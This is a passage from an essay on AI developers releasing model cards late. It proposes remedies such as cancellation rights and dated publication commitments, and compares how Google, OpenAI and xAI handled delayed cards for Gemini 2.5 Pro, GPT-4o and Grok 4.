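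An AI developer could adapt this by letting business customers leave within 30 days of the card's publication and pay only for the time they had used. The offer would cost the developer little if the card contained no surprises, because few customers would leave, but it would be expensive if the card contained something alarming. If the developer made the offer on launch day, before anyone had read the card, customers could therefore infer something about what it expected them to find. The offer wouldn't repair much if a business had to give up its data or pay a large fee to leave.

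The last addition is a commitment on when the next release's card will be published. This addresses the broken promise, which otherwise leaves outsiders with no reason to believe the next one, though it doesn't help people who used this model without a card. To be more credible than the earlier promises, the commitment has to name a day that outsiders can check, such as the first day of public access, whatever the release is called.

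Even a developer that did all of this couldn't undo a leak from someone's mailbox on day 5. It could compensate her, but she still wouldn't have been able to decide whether to accept the risk.

### How the late cards compare

None of the late cards described earlier came with all five, and most came with no more than two. Two weeks before Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave a reporter a weak reason for the delay, which was that the model was labeled "experimental". The card doesn't say when the dangerous-capability tests were run, and Google promised further results for the same model without giving a date. Google published the card for its later flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, at launch.

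OpenAI probably came closest to making good the omission with GPT-4o, although that card had the longest delay of all. At launch, the company had published its main conclusion about the model's risks and said that a card would follow. The card also gives the dates of its outside testing, early March to late June 2024, so readers could see that some of it took place before the release on 13 May and some afterwards. xAI's short card for Grok 4 did less than either company's.

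None of Google, OpenAI and xAI seems to have written to its early users about what the late card contained, or to have let businesses cancel contracts they had signed before it was published. Individual subscribers could usually cancel at the end of the month, so a special right to cancel would have added little for them, and a notice in the app would have helped them more.
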